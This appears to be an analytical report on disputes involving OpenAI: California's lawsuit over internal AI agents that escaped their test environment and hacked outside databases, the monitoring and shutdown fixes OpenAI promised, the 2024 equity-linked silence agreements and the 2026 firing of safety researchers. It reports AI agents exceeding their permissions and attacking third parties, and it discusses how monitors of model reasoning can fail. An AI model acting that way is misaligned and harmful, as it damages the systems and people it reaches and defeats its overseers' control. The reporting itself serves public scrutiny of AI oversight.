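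With this figure, OpenAI came close to answering the question Casar asked in August about models exceeding their permissions, and it gave the figure to a state official with subpoena power. How alarming the figure is depends on what counts as losing control. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and an agent that breaks into a hospital's records might each count as one incident. At least some of the incidents were serious if, as Bonta says, the known cases include cyberattacks on, or unauthorised access to, databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of sensitive health information.

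A count of 80 does not by itself prove that OpenAI concealed anything. The company may have judged many of the incidents too minor to publish, or may still have been investigating them. In July it had said only that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the attack, which is compatible with dozens of smaller incidents. But the public could not tell whether it had concealed anything, because OpenAI had published neither the total nor its criteria for disclosure.

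Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Casar had complained in September that he received links to published reports instead of records. His complaint supports Bonta's account, but OpenAI has not published its side of the exchange. Companies often contest how much a subpoena requires, and a judge can settle the question by looking at what OpenAI handed over.

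### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied to the lawsuit on the day Bonta filed it. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem and had "engaged" constructively with Bonta's office.

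There is some truth in the comparison. *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, reports that Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into unsuspecting companies without its knowledge. In September, Casar criticised Anthropic's answers in almost the same words he used for OpenAI's, and said that Anthropic, too, had failed to give a count. This shows that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, though not that every major lab has it.

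The comparison with other companies is a stronger argument against a court order than against Bonta's accusations. If agents escape at several companies, one rule for all of them would protect the public better than an order against one. OpenAI had asked California for such a rule in August. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing its models without enough protection and of misleading people about it, and other companies' failures do not show that OpenAI took enough care. Those failures may even help Bonta, because if every major lab knew that agents might do this, OpenAI knew too, which would make the attack easier to foresee.

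Pusateri's statement does not answer the foreseeability argument. It partly answers the charge of inadequate safeguards by describing improvements since July, but it does not describe the protection in place before the attack. It denies the charge of non-cooperation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer version in which the company said it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report". This overstates OpenAI's role, since Wijk and colleagues took no payment and their organisations published the report themselves.

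No later filing in the case is publicly known. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the practices. He also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Courts can count violations in other ways and reach much larger sums. The request for a court order is probably the most important part of the suit for OpenAI, because an order would let a judge enforce its safety promises.

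### The promised repairs

OpenAI's main promise in August was to isolate its models better. By its own account, it had blocked the hacking test on 20 July. In its research environment, it had also removed the service through which the agents escaped and at first cut off outgoing internet connections. OpenAI said that by late August some research was resuming under the new controls, while other work was waiting for further upgrades.

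OpenAI's first attempt to shut down the models was also incomplete. According to OpenAI, staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the prototype's family of models had stopped. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, a day after OpenAI told the public it had deactivated the prototype.

OpenAI also promised to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during tool use in reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra and similar models, the monitoring covers all tool use. Responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI follows it, this rule would address the decision of 27 June, when staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test run. In October, METR reported finding gaps in the monitoring OpenAI used on its internal agents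 in July. The automatic shutdown described in the letter to Casar was still in development.

Mills reported that OpenAI also announced on 16 November, the day Bonta sued, that the four outside organisations in its embedded assessments would monitor its systems during testing before release. OpenAI could not have arranged four assessments in a day, but it had known since September that Bonta was investigating, and that pressure may have influenced it. The arrangement addresses the weakness of the August investigation, which began only after the damage and covered a short period, but the evaluators still depend on OpenAI for their access.

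OpenAI and five other companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. These commitments are voluntary and are part of the AI accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired by the deadline may have to wait a month for standards to check against.

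## Whether staff and outside critics can speak freely

Much of the evidence against OpenAI in these disputes came from people who had worked there, and some of them spoke only anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their vested equity. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

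### How the exit agreements worked

On 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's thread, Kelsey Piper (2024) described the agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article for the news site Vox. Anyone who signed it promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed broke that promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

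OpenAI, a private company, paid staff partly in units of equity that vested, or became theirs, over time. In a letter that Vox later published, OpenAI told departing staff with vested units to sign a release of claims, a contract giving up the right to sue, within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The release came with the ban on criticism. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the employee had seven days to find a lawyer and decide before OpenAI's offer expired.

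Companies often ask employees they pay to leave not to criticise them, but they usually offer new money in return. Suppose an engineer leaves with $2 million of vested equity. An ordinary employer might offer her $50,000 to sign such an agreement, and she would keep the $2 million if she refused. At OpenAI, refusing put the $2 million at risk. The threat also had no end date, so she could lose the equity by criticising the company ten years later. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

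Kokotajlo, who later helped organise the June 2024 open letter, refused to sign the agreement when he left that spring and said publicly that he had given up a large sum. Outsiders could not know how many others had signed, because those who did also promised to keep the agreement secret. The silence of former staff before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content with OpenAI's safety work.

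### What Altman apologised for

In an 18 May post on X, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He conceded that earlier exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, which he said "should never have been something we had in any documents". He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" as head of OpenAI, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said staff had been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

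Altman's response is the clearest concession OpenAI has made in any of these disputes. He named the fault, took the blame and promised to correct it. But he admitted fault only for the threat to equity, and did not say it had been wrong to ask for lifelong silence or to make people hide the agreement.

Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity also offered limited reassurance, because a threat can be effective without being carried out, and OpenAI made this one every time it sent the letter. Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, reported it as a policy that the company had never used.

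On 22 May, Vox published documents that cast doubt on Altman's account of what he had known. According to Business Insider, on 10 April 2023 he had signed incorporation papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Piper wrote that several passages in those papers gave the company almost unlimited power over former employees' equity. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed a secret non-disclosure agreement. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that Altman probably did know.

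The documents show that Altman had the chance to know, but not that he knew. Chief executives sign long legal papers without reading them closely, and the papers he signed set up the holding company's powers, while his denial was about how OpenAI was using such powers on people who left. Kwon's position was more awkward, because the condition was in plain language in a letter with his name on it. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, he acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, said the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and took the blame for how long that had taken. By his account, OpenAI knew of the problem in April, but it did not release its former employees until Vox had reported it.

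At first, as the blogger thezvi pointed out, OpenAI only invited people who had already signed to contact Altman privately. Someone afraid of the company would have had to identify themselves to its chief executive. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the bans on criticism or on recruiting its staff. It said it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

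| What Vox reported | What OpenAI's leaders said in May 2024 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Exit papers threatened vested equity | The provision should never have been there | Conceded |
| The threat pushed people into lifelong silence | OpenAI had never taken any equity, and would release most former staff from the ban | Partly answered |
| Senior executives had signed the documents behind it | Altman had not known; Kwon blamed himself for the delay | Denied, as to Altman's knowledge |

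### Mutual agreements and share sales

In July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman and asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Kwon answered that the company had voided these agreements for current and former employees, except where they were mutual. He said it had told staff so in May, then sent a second message and updated its documents in July.

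Such an exception is reasonable in principle. If a departing manager and the company each promise not to criticise the other, the company can't expect to escape its own promise by releasing her from hers. But the people most able to negotiate such terms are likely to be senior, and senior people know the most about how OpenAI makes safety decisions. Kwon did not say how many mutual agreements there were, so the senators could not tell whether the exception covered two people or fifty.

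In question 3, the senators asked whether OpenAI would remove provisions that let it shut people out of tender offers, which are sales of shares to investors that the company arranges. Since OpenAI had no public stock, employees could usually turn their shares into cash only through these sales. If OpenAI could choose who took part, it could pressure a critic without canceling her shares, by leaving her with millions of dollars in stock that she could not sell.

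Kwon replied that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, regardless of what people had signed. That was a good answer about vested equity, which Altman had already addressed, but it left out share sales. OpenAI had told staff something about including former employees in future offers, and it had little to gain from excluding them after its public embarrassment. Kwon could probably have given the senators the commitment they wanted with almost no downside for the company. Without it, former employees were left to wonder whether criticizing OpenAI might still exclude them from a sale. A stock-market listing, which OpenAI was preparing in 2026, would remove most of the company's leverage over them because shareholders could then sell to anyone.

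On 1 August, the day after Kwon's letter, Altman posted that in May OpenAI had voided provisions giving it the right to cancel vested equity, a right he said it had never used. The letter had been less frank about this, and Altman's apology in May had described the provision only as something in the exit papers.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

By then the exit agreements had also become a legal matter. On 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, about a complaint they had made to it. *The Washington Post* reported the letter on 13 July. The whistleblowers alleged "systemic violations" of an SEC rule that forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the commission. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan list four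 of their allegations in the letter that Senator Warren's office (2024) published on 8 August:

- bans on criticism that made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations;
- a duty to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- a duty to keep the agreements confidential, even where the agreements themselves broke the law;
- a requirement to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

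An employee who needs the company's consent to report it has to warn the company first, which defeats most of the purpose of reporting. The payments matter because the SEC can give a whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of a large penalty, enough to make up for a lost career. The rule forbids a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, to stop such reports, so Altman's defence that OpenAI never took back any equity would be much less persuasive to the SEC than it was on X.

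In reply, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Post* that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, that debate about the technology was essential, and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. She did not say whether the earlier agreements had broken the law. The whistleblowers had already written that enforcement was "critical" even if OpenAI was reforming, because otherwise other AI companies would go on expecting a "code of silence".

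Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against restrictive confidentiality agreements for over a decade, took up the complaint. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that his staff had spoken to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. He gave Altman two weeks to provide the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations into the company since 2023, and the number of employees who had asked OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities.

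His question about permission was hard for OpenAI to answer well. If nobody had asked for permission, people might have had nothing to report, or they might have been afraid to ask. If some people had asked, they believed they needed the company's permission, which is roughly what the whistleblowers alleged.

To check Kwon's assurances, Warren and Trahan, both Democrats, asked for the messages OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July, the updated documents and every version of the employee handbook since January 2022. An outsider could have used the handbooks to check when the company began telling staff they could go to the government. They also asked whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used its Integrity Line. They linked the issue to Altman's private investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, which they argued might strengthen his incentive to release products quickly.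 They set a deadline of 22 August.

In May 2025, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to forbid retaliation against AI workers who report serious dangers or violations. The bill would protect them regardless of the rules in a company's handbook.

### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025 some of OpenAI's outside critics also complained of pressure. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was suing OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and OpenAI's lawyers used the case to subpoena documents from nonprofit groups that had criticised the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home that August while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted, among other things, his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for SB 53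 at the time, and Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said he had received a similar demand.

Kwon defended the subpoenas on X. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and had not fully disclosed who funded it, and that this raised fair questions about whether Musk was behind it. He added that a group that enters a lawsuit should expect the normal legal process, and that lawyers commonly use deputies to deliver papers. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode.

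Kwon's argument justifies the questions about funding, at least for Encode, because a company facing a rival's lawsuit is entitled to ask whether that rival is paying the groups that support him. The argument is much less convincing as a reason to demand Calvin's messages with legislators about a safety bill, and it does not explain the demand to the Midas Project, which had filed no brief for Musk. Some people at OpenAI shared the concern, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that the affair did not seem great and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

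In 2024 OpenAI released most former staff from the promise of silence in their exit agreements. But its later demand for messages with former employees will make them more hesitant to write to a watchdog if they know the company may obtain what they write.

### Three dismissals in the autumn of 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

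A week later they published a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak" and that nobody could now tell what was allowed. They denied a rumour that they had leaked information for an article in *The Information* on 1 September about models that are harder to monitor. They wrote that they did not know who had, and that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such models. They also denied a rumour that one of them had shared a memo addressed to the board, and wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

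Each also gave an individual account, in the letter or on X.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Research on monitoring models through their written reasoning; contact for METR | The way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | "Talking to METR was my job"; he had tried to follow the policies as they stood |
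| Balesni | Alignment tests; commitments between companies to keep models monitorable | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked secrets | He had never shared company secrets, had removed sensitive details and had kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Co-leader of the safety cases programme | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

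Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company described a "significant breach of trust" going beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.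 It also said it was "deeply sad" about the outcome and praised the researchers for their willingness to challenge ideas.

OpenAI gave journalists a little more detail. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said the three had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that some of the mishandling involved such a group, which fits Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him.

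OpenAI also released an internal memo from an unnamed research leader, which the company said had gone to staff on Wednesday 7 October, the day before the researchers went public. The leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, so the company must have known at least the substance of their letter before it was published. The leader also told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

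### What each side has shown

Neither side has published the records that would settle the dispute. The researchers made specific claims under their own names, and OpenAI could check those claims against its files. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, the department should have a record of the request, and the executive would know whether she had reported the email within minutes. The researchers' accounts are still one-sided, and a person who has broken a rule may sincerely describe what they did as normal practice. They also declined or ignored NPR's requests for interviews, which would have let a reporter test their accounts.

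OpenAI has not named a policy the three researchers broke or a specific act of misconduct. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, noted that the company gave no details beyond saying that it needed a high degree of trust. Employers have good reasons to say little: the details may be confidential, former employees have some claim to privacy, and anything the company says may come up in a lawsuit. But OpenAI accused the three by name of a pattern of misconduct without making enough detail public for them to answer.

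The main open question is how clear the rules were. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that managers were writing the internal policies "in real time". A dated copy of the rules on sharing information with METR would do much to show who was right. If OpenAI wrote them after Korbak's conversations, it dismissed him for something it had not yet forbidden. If it wrote them before, "talking to METR was my job" is a weak defence, because a job can include talking to METR and still limit what an employee may tell it.

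The three dismissed employees all worked on matters that could slow the company down, which is some evidence for their view. Wang, for instance, says she coined the term "pacing", which more than a thousand AI company employees used in a July 2026 letter asking for the means to slow AI development. But this evidence is weak, because employees who deal with outside organisations every week also have the most chances to break rules about sharing information, so a company enforcing those rules honestly would dismiss people from the same group.

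Wang wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. She may have meant Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom the company fired in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had removed the sensitive parts of a safety document before sending it to outside researchers, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his firing. Employees who have heard of both cases will probably be careful about emailing outside researchers, though two cases do not prove a policy of retaliation.

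California's SB 53 offers these employees only limited help. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the gravest safety risks when they report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Balesni's discussions with his managers and board members might qualify if he was reporting a danger of that kind, but his conversations with other companies' researchers probably would not. The three did not threaten to sue in their letter.

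### Whether OpenAI followed the recommendations

The researchers made three recommendations, and OpenAI said it agreed with them. Events in the following weeks give some idea of how much that agreement meant in practice.

They asked OpenAI to keep the promise Altman had made on 12 September to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. They worried that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. In its statement, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It did so in November, and the assessors included METR and Apollo Research, Balesni's former employer. METR's inclusion weighs against the idea that OpenAI dismissed Korbak to get rid of METR, although it may still have wanted a contact who told METR less.

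They also asked OpenAI not to go ahead with changes that make its models harder to monitor. Companies now catch much misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and they can lose that check by building models that do more of their thinking without writing it down. The researchers quoted Pachocki, the chief scientist, who had called this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". OpenAI replied that keeping models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, itself included. The researchers had asked for more than an industry commitment, because they wanted companies to hold back such changes for as long as their safety depends on monitoring. A company could sincerely support an industry agreement and keep building harder-to-read models until its rivals signed one.

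Their remaining request was for an open culture, including clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI's November protocols for embedded assessors cover their discussions with employees and would probably have helped Korbak. The protocols do not obviously help someone who, like Balesni, is negotiating with people at other companies.

### From an apology to a denial

In May 2024 Altman admitted a fault under his own name within about a day. In October 2026 OpenAI denied the charge, in an unsigned statement and a memo whose author it did not name, and stood by its decision. The evidence partly explains the difference. Vox had the exit papers, so Altman could not plausibly deny the threat. The company said it had never carried out the threat, so it lost little by promising never to do so. The three researchers had no such document, and OpenAI could not have reinstated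 them without admitting that its investigation was wrong.

Whether OpenAI's staff can speak freely has also become harder to check. The 2024 exit agreement was a standard text that the company sent to many people, so anyone could read a leaked copy and see what it forbade. The limits on talking to METR in 2026 depended on internal policies, managers' approval and an investigation, and most employees could see none of these in full.

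The researchers' letter is some evidence that the 2024 reform has lasted. Under the old exit papers, a former employee who published such criticism could have lost every vested share. Korbak, Wang and Balesni published the letter about a week after OpenAI dismissed them, and none reported a threat to their equity.
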